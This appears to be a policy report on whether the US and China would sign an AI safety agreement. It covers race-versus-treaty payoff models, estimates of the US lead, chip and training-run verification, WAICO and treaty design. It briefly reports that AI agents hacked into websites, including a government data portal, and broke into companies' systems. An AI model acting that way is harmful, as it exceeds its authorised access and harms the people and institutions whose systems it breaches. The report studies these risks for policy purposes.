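Aarne and Petrie say that a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning may still gain by joining, given plausible values. This is true, but only if the country believes that the risk is above one in six, which is higher than the 10 per cent in their main example.

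### What the follower could offer

The follower can change the result by making the agreement worth more to the leader. At a 10 per cent risk, the leader needs at least 1.08 from the agreement, so the follower has to give up a little over 0.08. The follower would gain from the agreement even if it gave up 0.7, because racing with a 20 per cent chance of winning is worth only 0.27 to it.

An agreement is worth 2 to the two countries combined, while a race is worth *U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*), or 1.35 in this example. If the race is worth less than 2, the two can divide the gains so that both benefit from signing, assuming that the follower can pass value to the leader without loss. If winning were worth 3, a race at 10 per cent risk would be worth 2.7, and no concession could persuade the leader to sign.

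The follower also has to make its offer believable. If it promises ten years of trade concessions in return for a slowdown now, it could withdraw them once it has caught up. The leader would probably prefer a benefit it receives immediately, or limits that permanently favor it, such as by letting it train larger models than the follower.

### Where the assumptions matter

The model assumes that the agreement is worth the same to both countries. On those terms, the follower should want a deal even if it thinks there is no risk, since racing would be worth only 0.3 to it. A freeze at today's capabilities would instead keep the leader ahead, so it might be worth 1.2 to the leader and 0.8 to the follower. Fakti.bg's *US and China enter new phase of AI battle* reports that many people in China see Western warnings about AI as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies. The model doesn't predict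 this reaction, which may be partly because they expect a freeze rather than an equal agreement.

The model also assumes that a race has one winner. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, say it is not at all clear that AI could give one country a decisive advantage, because that country would also need to protect itself from unacceptable retaliation. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* adds that a lead of a few months has little military value, since armed forces take years to absorb AI. If nobody can win decisively, a race leaves both countries roughly where an agreement would, but adds a risk of catastrophe. Signing is then better if that risk is above zero, unless the limits slow economic growth too much.

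The leader's government may not see it that way. In September 2026 President Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were raising "things that won't happen", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). A government that believes both statements will value winning highly and think catastrophe unlikely, and each belief makes racing more attractive to it, even if the follower's government is much more worried. If the leader in the example puts the risk at 5 per cent, it expects 1.14 from racing, so the follower would have to offer it more than it would offer a leader who shared its fears.

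Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes agreement look easier than it is. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, racing at a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe is worth 0.8 × (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 1.04, and the leader no longer gains by signing.

A promise by the leader not to threaten its rival's survival would also make defeat less frightening. But Patell and Guest think such promises are hard to believe. A penalty that would deter the United States today might not deter a much more powerful United States later, and a future government might have different goals.

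In the model, there is also no risk of catastrophe once both countries have signed. In practice, a signatory could cheat, a country outside the agreement could build a dangerous system, or the limits could be too loose. If signing leaves a 5 per cent risk, the agreement is worth 0.95 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.96 from racing at a 20 per cent risk. The leader may therefore reject a weak agreement when it would have signed a stronger one.

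Finally, nobody knows the probabilities. The formula gives the same answer for a government that thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 40 per cent as for one that is sure it is 20 per cent. But the uncertain government has more reason to want an agreement it can leave when it learns more.

### How far ahead is the United States?

A country's capability lead is how far its best AI systems are ahead of another country's, usually stated in months. Fakti.bg reports that in September Trump put the American lead over China at "maybe a year, even a year and a half".

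Most researchers put the gap at around half that. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), compared 35 models on 16 sets of tasks and put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The tests DeepSeek chose to report suggested a gap of only about two months, but the model did worse on others, including some that were not public.

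Estimates of the American lead can also change quickly after a new release. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead might have collapsed. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing bodies, found the model significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the latest leading systems. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* was reporting that the gap might grow to nine months.

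Estimates differ partly because people measure different things. Epoch AI also found a four-month gap in 2026 between the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so people can easily mistake this for the gap between the countries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead measured by public release dates, because American companies often use their best models internally first.

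Trump's figure is therefore high but not impossible. In PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. 'leading China by a lot' in AI?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment estimated that a Chinese company matches the best new American AI model after six to 18 months. The bigger problem for the model is that nobody knows how to convert a lead in months into a probability of winning, so a seven-month lead might mean an 80 per cent chance or a 55 per cent chance.

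### Why a shrinking lead can push either way

A smaller lead makes racing less attractive because the leader is less likely to win. At a 10 per cent risk, racing is worth 1.08 to a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning, but just under 0.95 to one with a 70 per cent chance.

The race may also become more dangerous as the lead narrows. A country that is far ahead can give up part of its lead to take more care over safety. Suppose this lowers its chance of winning from 80 to 75 per cent but cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent. Racing is then worth 1.01 instead of 0.96, so the country no longer needs the agreement. A country that is only just ahead would risk losing its lead if it slowed down, so it has more reason to sign.

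But a smaller lead also makes the leader more vulnerable to cheating. Suppose inspectors take six months to discover another country's secret project, and the leader makes no progress in that time while the other country advances. A leader that started twelve months ahead would still be six months ahead, but one that started four months ahead would be two months behind. The leader with the shorter lead would need faster detection before it could safely sign.

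Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly argues that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down without China. Qian quotes this view in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer, but the policies they supported implied that a larger lead was always better.

That attitude could prevent an agreement. Widening the lead before negotiating makes a slowdown safer, but it also raises the leader's chance of winning, which gives it less reason to sign.

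The lead might also survive a slowdown better than it seems, because Chinese companies get some of their progress from American work, including by distillation (training a model on another model's answers). tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the important gap is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down.

ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that American companies have about 16 times the computing power of their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. If American companies held new models back for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to distill them.

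ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its companies, although limits on computing power would reduce its lead. The evidence on distillation is thin, so the estimate could be well off. If it is roughly right, the leader has a third option, slowing down alone, which the model omits. This option makes signing less urgent but does not directly limit what China builds.

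### What inspectors could check

In the model, verification changes the chance that a country that cheats will win. If the other side detects the cheating quickly, neither gains much of a head start, and Aarne and Petrie expect the first cheater's chance of winning to stay near 50 per cent. The main verification options require very different kinds of access.

| What to check | Access needed | What a rival could learn | Readiness |
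|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Size and layout of each site | Could begin now |
| Hidden data centres | Satellites, power records, informants | Location of secret sites | Reliable only for large sites |
| Large training runs | Chip records, network measurements, repeated calculations | Training methods and code, unless hardware hides them | Mostly still in development |
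| Model tests | A copy of the model on secure chips | Its abilities and weaknesses, or the model itself if security fails | Early versions only |

Declared chips are the easiest to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Future chips could report their rough location, based on how quickly they answer signals from servers around the world. Inspectors would then not need to enter the building, but a government that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the chip's location.

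New chips are also fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only three firms produce the fast memory that advanced AI chips need and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. They think that tracking new chips and monitoring known sites would work, but that finding hidden sites is the weak point.

Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. They located the buildings for only 15 per cent, though they looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A government with 100,000 such chips could spread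 them over twenty sites of 5,000, each too small for satellites to find reliably, and try to train one model across all of them.

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what they are being used for. A data centre could keep a log of every job, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the jobs to see whether the results match. But repeating jobs could expose a company's code and data unless the inspectors used a computer that both countries trusted, and no such computer exists yet.

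Software can also recognise AI training from power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports 95 per cent accuracy in trials, but nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work.

Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler method that reveals much less. Inspectors could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. To check this, inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code.

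Tests of finished models have a different weakness, because a government could submit a harmless model for testing and use another. Secure areas on a chip could show that the model in use is the one that was tested, and could run only software that both countries had approved. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a determined state, and the tests are still unreliable for many important properties.

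As methods improve, developers may need fewer chips to build a dangerous model. One draft agreement would therefore restrict some AI research as well as chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check compliance with research restrictions. Such inspections would probably be the hardest to accept, because they could reveal unpublished research, which rivals most want to see.

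### Chips that report only the verdict

Coe and Vaynman found that arms control inspections that expose cheating also expose other secrets. The secure processors that Aarne and Petrie propose are meant to solve this problem. A processor could confirm that a chip had been used within the rules without revealing the rest of the chip's computations.

Each country would also have to trust that the other had not tampered with the processors. Two rival blocs could each build one processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

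The processors could either report violations or block them. If they only report, a country that abandons the agreement can immediately use all its chips to race. Blocking prevents this, but a country that secretly finds a way around the block gains a larger advantage, because its rival's chips are still restricted.

Ansari rates twenty hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Chips that measure their own computing would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Until then, they say, physical inspections can often do the same job. The first methods available are therefore among the most intrusive, and the leading country has the most secrets to protect.

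### When the limits would end

A country is also likely to ask how long the limits would last. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power used to train a model, made when the American lead is about seven months. He distinguishes conditions for raising the cap from conditions for ending the agreement. He reviewed treaties on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none specified an achievement that would end it. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

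The obvious conditions for raising the cap all have problems. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the year before it preparing to race, whether or not AI had become safer. A period without serious AI accidents is weak evidence that more powerful systems would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause one deliberately. Progress in safety research is closest to what matters, but experts do not yet agree on how much would be enough. Governments might also refuse to join if a panel of experts could keep the limits in place against their wishes.

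Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, which the members would have to approve. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could also leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

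Ansari expects the measuring chips to take more than five years to develop and come into wide use, so the first agreement would probably have to rely on physical inspections for its whole five-year term.

The terms for leaving an agreement affect whether a government signs it, because the government may later change its mind about the risk. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning and thinks the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 5 or 25 per cent. At the average risk of 15 per cent, racing is worth 1.02, so the leader refuses a permanent agreement worth 1.

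Suppose the leader can sign, learn the true risk and then decide whether to leave. If the risk is 25 per cent, it stays and gets a payoff of 1. If the risk is 5 per cent, it leaves and gets 1.14 from racing. Signing is worth 1.07 on average, so the leader joins. The follower is less secure than under a permanent agreement, but it expects about 0.64, compared with 0.26 from an immediate race.

The right to leave can persuade the leader to sign only if it keeps its lead while the agreement lasts. If the follower catches up enough to cut the leader's chance of winning to 65 per cent, racing at a 5 per cent risk is worth 0.93. The leader would then stay in the agreement whatever it learned, so the right to leave would add no value to signing, and the leader would refuse to sign.

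## Would the leading AI power accept a safety body led by its rival?

The payoff model's result does not depend on who runs an agreement, but the United States would care a great deal. The closest thing to a test is WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China founded in Shanghai in 2026.

The United States will probably not join WAICO. If it stays several months ahead of China, WAICO keeps its present powers, and no AI disaster changes leaders' minds, the chance that it joins by the end of 2030 is probably below 5 per cent. This estimate is a judgement based on a few precedents, mainly the China-led development bank. The bank offered its members more than WAICO does and attracted most American allies, yet the United States has still not joined after eleven years. The estimate does not cover a Chinese-led body that could test or limit advanced models, whose terms would matter more.

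### How much pressure WAICO can apply

WAICO can do most of its planned work without the United States, because China can train officials, supply models and match countries with companies on its own. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees the organisation mostly as a container for projects that China was already running with individual countries.

Unlike development work, safety work would require American cooperation. A body that tested the most powerful models before release would need access to American ones, and a body that limited training would have to cover American data centres. Washington could demand better terms if WAICO took on these tasks, but WAICO has no reason to offer them while it remains a development organisation.

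The United States loses almost nothing by staying out at present. Unlike the ozone treaty, WAICO does not restrict trade with non-members, so American companies can sell to all 38 signatories. Technical standards could later change that. If members agreed that their hospitals and ministries would buy only AI systems certified by a laboratory in a member country, an American company would have to show its model to a foreign laboratory or lose the sale. Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt binding principles without a new treaty, and that UN discussions might then draw on them. WAICO has not yet adopted any, and a strict purchasing rule would also hurt members that rely on American systems.

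American allies have not put pressure on Washington by joining. None of the 29 founders was a member of the European Union or the G7, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. The Cypriot outlet Philenews says the news site Rapporteur reported in October that China had offered the European Commission a place, and that the Commission had told experts from EU governments about the offer. According to the Russian agency Interfax, a Commission spokesman denied that the Commission had received any official invitation and mentioned that the EU had recently joined the American-led Pax Silica. Both accounts could be true if China made the offer informally.

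Magliveras expects the EU to stay out because it already has a binding AI law. If the EU does join, American conduct may be the reason. Blablová notes that sudden American restrictions on foreign access to models could make China look like the more predictable partner.

WAICO also controls little that the United States needs. Analysts cited by Financial Express divide power over AI into access to chips, the ability to train models, access to finished models, and influence over standards. The United States is ahead in much of this, and China's main strength is in finished models that anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, according to The Next Web, while Google's Gemma had 418 million and Meta's Llama 227 million across 2026.

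China cannot use these downloads to exclude anyone, because Americans can use the models too. To gain leverage, China would have to withhold the models from non-members of WAICO, and they would then lose much of their appeal. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites reports that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models. But the export controls that China proposed in October exempt technology that companies have already made public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. To have go-it-alone power, WAICO must be able to make the United States worse off by going ahead, and it cannot do that without something to withhold.

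### Five possible American responses

A government can respond to a rival's institution in several ways at once. By December 2026, the United States was competing with China for partners while also talking to it directly.

| Response | What would appear first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the body | Officials stop mentioning WAICO | Pressure on partners to stay out of it |
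| Build a competing body | An allied organisation with a budget and testing staff | Allies decline, or Washington refuses to give it any authority |
| Deal directly with China | A written definition of an AI incident, with a named office at each end | A serious incident that one government hides from the other |
| Cooperate on technical work without joining | Joint test results, or American observers at WAICO meetings | A ban on such contacts |
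| Join a redesigned successor | American requests for particular changes to the terms | Refusal after China grants those changes |

Ignoring the body makes sense for Washington if the body does little and US allies stay out. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS that China's bid to lead AI governance was "more aspirational than impactful" for now. Washington has not quite ignored the body, since the State Department drafted a letter warning partners against duplicate initiatives. If few of the 38 signatories ratify the agreement, US officials may decide such warnings are unnecessary.

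The United States could attract partners to a competing body by offering chips and models. But its existing coalition, Pax Silica, deals with supply chains. To build a safety body, the administration would have to give an international organisation some authority over AI, which it has opposed at the United Nations and elsewhere. The competition will therefore probably remain about trade and technology until an administration with different views takes office.

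Direct negotiation suits a problem that two countries largely control. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next step was to agree on protocols for uncontrollable AI agents, and for cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. The governments also have not explained how anyone would monitor the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced in November, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

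Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks President Donald Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. But Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Talks feel safe to a country with a comfortable lead, but a treaty with limits would require it to give up some of that lead.

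Technical cooperation without membership would resemble the World Bank's joint loans with China's development bank. WAICO's Council can grant observer status, according to SESEC, so American experts might attend meetings without their government ratifying anything. The China AI Safety and Development Association may be a more natural partner. Its main job is to represent China in international talks, including with other countries' AI safety institutes, according to a June 2025 study by the Carnegie Endowment. At the time, it did not seem set up to test advanced models itself, so American testers might have had little to learn from it.

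The United States can also get much of what it wants without cooperation. Its testers can download open-weight Chinese models and examine them without China's permission, as long as China keeps releasing them. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models, because American developers do not release the weights. China would therefore gain more from an exchange of models, and the United States would probably want something else in return, such as reports of accidents inside Chinese companies.

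Joining a redesigned successor would require the most change. The president would have to see a danger that the United States could not handle alone, and China would have to give up some control. A treaty would also need the Senate's consent. The American vote against the UN's scientific panel suggests that removing China from the leadership would not be enough to persuade the current administration. The United States has perhaps a 5 to 10 per cent chance of joining a successor by the end of 2030. Most of that chance comes from the possibility that a disaster occurs or that a president with different views takes office in January 2029.

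### If the United States led the body

China would probably be more willing to join an American-led body than the United States would be to join a Chinese-led one. A country that is behind gains more from limits on a race, and the United States controls chips that China wants.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, shows how chips could persuade countries to accept oversight. He compares four institutions:

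- national rules for companies that train the largest models
- an International AI Agency that would monitor those rules and share the benefits of AI, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency
- a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries without agency-certified rules could not import advanced chips
- a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the largest models

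In all four, Belfield treats access to chips as a key reason to take part. The threat to withhold them is credible because many of the steps in making them can each be done by only one to three companies in the world. By comparison, each dual-use item that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Belfield thus assumes that governments will accept oversight if they need chips badly enough, which is plausible for most countries. An offer to lift American chip controls would be a real inducement for China, but Washington has not made one. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said export controls were not on the agenda when the two governments discussed AI in September, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Such an offer may also lose value over time. In November Bessent reported few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chip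 while China built its own chips, although he thought China was probably many years behind.

A Chinese-led body could not use chips to persuade the United States to accept it, because the United States can already get any chips the body could offer.

China would have other reasons for caution. Its foreign ministry dismissed American executives' calls to slow AI development as "fear-mongering", The Business Times reports. Chinese leaders say AI must stay under human control, but according to Chatham House, in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. Those bodies are unlikely to let foreign inspectors overrule them. Belfield also leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the joint project, so China would be asked to accept arrangements the United States and its allies had already designed.

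If China asked for chips or equal votes in return for accepting inspection, that would be an early sign that it was willing to accept a safety body led by the United States. If the United States offered both and China still refused, China's objection would be to inspection itself or to American leadership.

### Designs that would lower the cost of joining

If the United States joined WAICO as it stands, it would have one vote among 39. If the members could not reach consensus and all of them voted, 26 votes would pass a decision. The United States would need 13 other members to vote with it to block one, and no G7 or EU country was among the founders.

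A veto would remove this risk, as it did for American senators in 1945. It would also let either power block an investigation of its own companies. That would be tolerable in a body that mostly shared information, but it would cripple one that had to respond to violations.

Basing the body in a neutral country would be a smaller concession. The UN held its first dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, and a safety body could meet there too. China would lose some prestige, and neither power would control the visas or the building. But moving the headquarters would not settle who sets the agenda. The two countries could appoint joint chairs to set it together, although a dispute over Taiwan might then stop all the work.

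The founders could also give the body a narrower remit than WAICO's. If it dealt only with runaway agents and biological weapons, it would expose fewer secrets, and American critics would have a harder time calling it global governance.

Each power could check compliance by its own means, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, so neither would have to trust a secretariat that the other might influence. Smaller members would have to rely on the two powers' findings, because few could check compliance themselves.

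*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement led jointly by the United States and China. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to stop companies from building AI much smarter than people until it is safe. The two countries would be the first members of the Executive Council governing the agreement. With only two members, presumably neither could outvote the other. Each could also verify compliance to its own satisfaction.

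The body's remit would be broad. Companies could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and training runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban some AI research.

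Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead, that its inspections might leak sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Belfield relies on chips to make governments willing, but Scher and colleagues assume that American and Chinese leaders will come to fear superintelligence as an extreme danger. They then expect nearly all other countries to follow, with sanctions to persuade any that hold out.

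The plan describes what leaders could sign once they were frightened, but it doesn't explain the hardest step, which is what would frighten them. Scher and colleagues do outline a version that builds up in stages. Leaders who were only partly convinced might accept the early stages, but they could also stop there.

If the body were redesigned with two chairs, a Swiss headquarters and a veto for each power, it would no longer be rival-led, so American membership would not show that Washington accepted Chinese leadership. China would accept such a redesign only if it wanted cooperation on safety more than credit for the institution. It could still keep WAICO as a development organisation in Shanghai while the two powers negotiated a separate safety agreement.

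### Incidents, the lead and pressure at home

A serious AI incident could quickly push both governments toward or away from cooperation, depending on who seemed responsible. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it was unclear how one government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. If the other government believed the assurance, both would have reason to strengthen the incident channel, but if it did not, the accident could end the talks.

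AI incidents have so far not led to limits on the technology. By September several AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, but Trump still rejected new rules and slower development because he wanted to keep the US lead over China, according to Deutschlandfunk's *USA und China sprechen über Informationsaustausch bei KI-Entwicklung* (2026).

A narrower lead could make a binding agreement more attractive, but Washington has first tried to widen the lead again, mainly through chip controls. Bessent has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the race, The Business Times reports. A government that believes this will probably keep using export controls as long as they seem to work. It may offer limits only after the controls have failed, when it will have less to bargain with.

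Some of the pressure to slow down comes from the American AI industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported his call.

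In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed measures in November including outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic US representative, went further that month and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

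The administration has resisted. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. David Sacks, one of his advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Bessent complained in September that AI companies claimed a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe while lobbying for protection from lawsuits. Doing both looks self-serving, but it does not show that their risk estimate is wrong.

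The calls for pacing do not involve the United States joining WAICO, but they could make another agreement easier for it to accept. If Congress required outside testing of American models, an international duty to test them would mean little change. France and China similarly joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after they had begun to follow most of its rules.

What voters would do is harder to predict. Republicans suffered losses in the November 2026 midterm elections, but those results are little evidence of voters' views on AI. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, thought a farm-trade deal with China could help Trump after the losses and would be easier to reach than a deal on AI. Even if the new Congress passed rules on AI, Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

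### Where the historical comparisons are weakest

Private companies build the most advanced AI, unlike nuclear weapons, which governments built, so a government may promise something that its companies will not do, or may not know what they have built. But private companies also made the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and governments got them to stop. Anthropic also complied when the US government restricted foreign access to two of its models in June 2026. Belfield adds that rules for the largest training runs would need to cover only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. AI companies may still be hard to regulate, because they may understand their models much better than regulators do and can lobby against the regulators.

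AI also changes much faster than diplomacy usually does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers could compress decades of technological progress into years or months. People and institutions would not speed up to match. If the events of the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that deciding within twenty-four hours would have been much riskier.

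France and China took twenty-four years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an AI agreement that took as long would probably come too late. Governments can move faster when they want to. The Paris Agreement took effect within a year of its adoption, and the United States and China agreed on their incident channel four months after announcing AI talks. But in both cases the American president could act alone. A treaty with inspectors would need legislation, trained staff and equipment that does not yet exist. The older cases are therefore a better guide to why great powers change position than to how long they take.

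Another difference is that nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas inspectors can watch a government destroy a missile. The Next Web reports that users had made more than 300,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026. No agreement could undo that, but one could still limit future, more powerful models, because training them takes thousands of scarce chips. Nuclear inspectors similarly track the material needed for a bomb because they cannot erase knowledge of how to build one. This approach fails if developers learn to train dangerous models with few chips.

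The hardest objection to answer is that governments do not agree on the danger. By 1946 everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city, but AI researchers still disagree about whether advanced AI would be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), President Trump has repeatedly dismissed such fears, while President Xi Jinping has taken a more measured tone.

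Rivals have signed agreements before without agreeing about the danger. Soviet leaders could sign the 1972 treaty without believing American arguments about missile defence, and smog may have influenced China's climate target as much as global warming did. Bessent has said that he wants a "shared vision of common goals and common threats", and a short list of threats may be enough for an incident channel. Limits on training would require the leading power to give up much more, so its government would need to be more convinced of the danger. The missile treaties also covered launchers that both sides could count, whereas governments have no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. Even two governments with the same fears could therefore disagree about which models to restrict.
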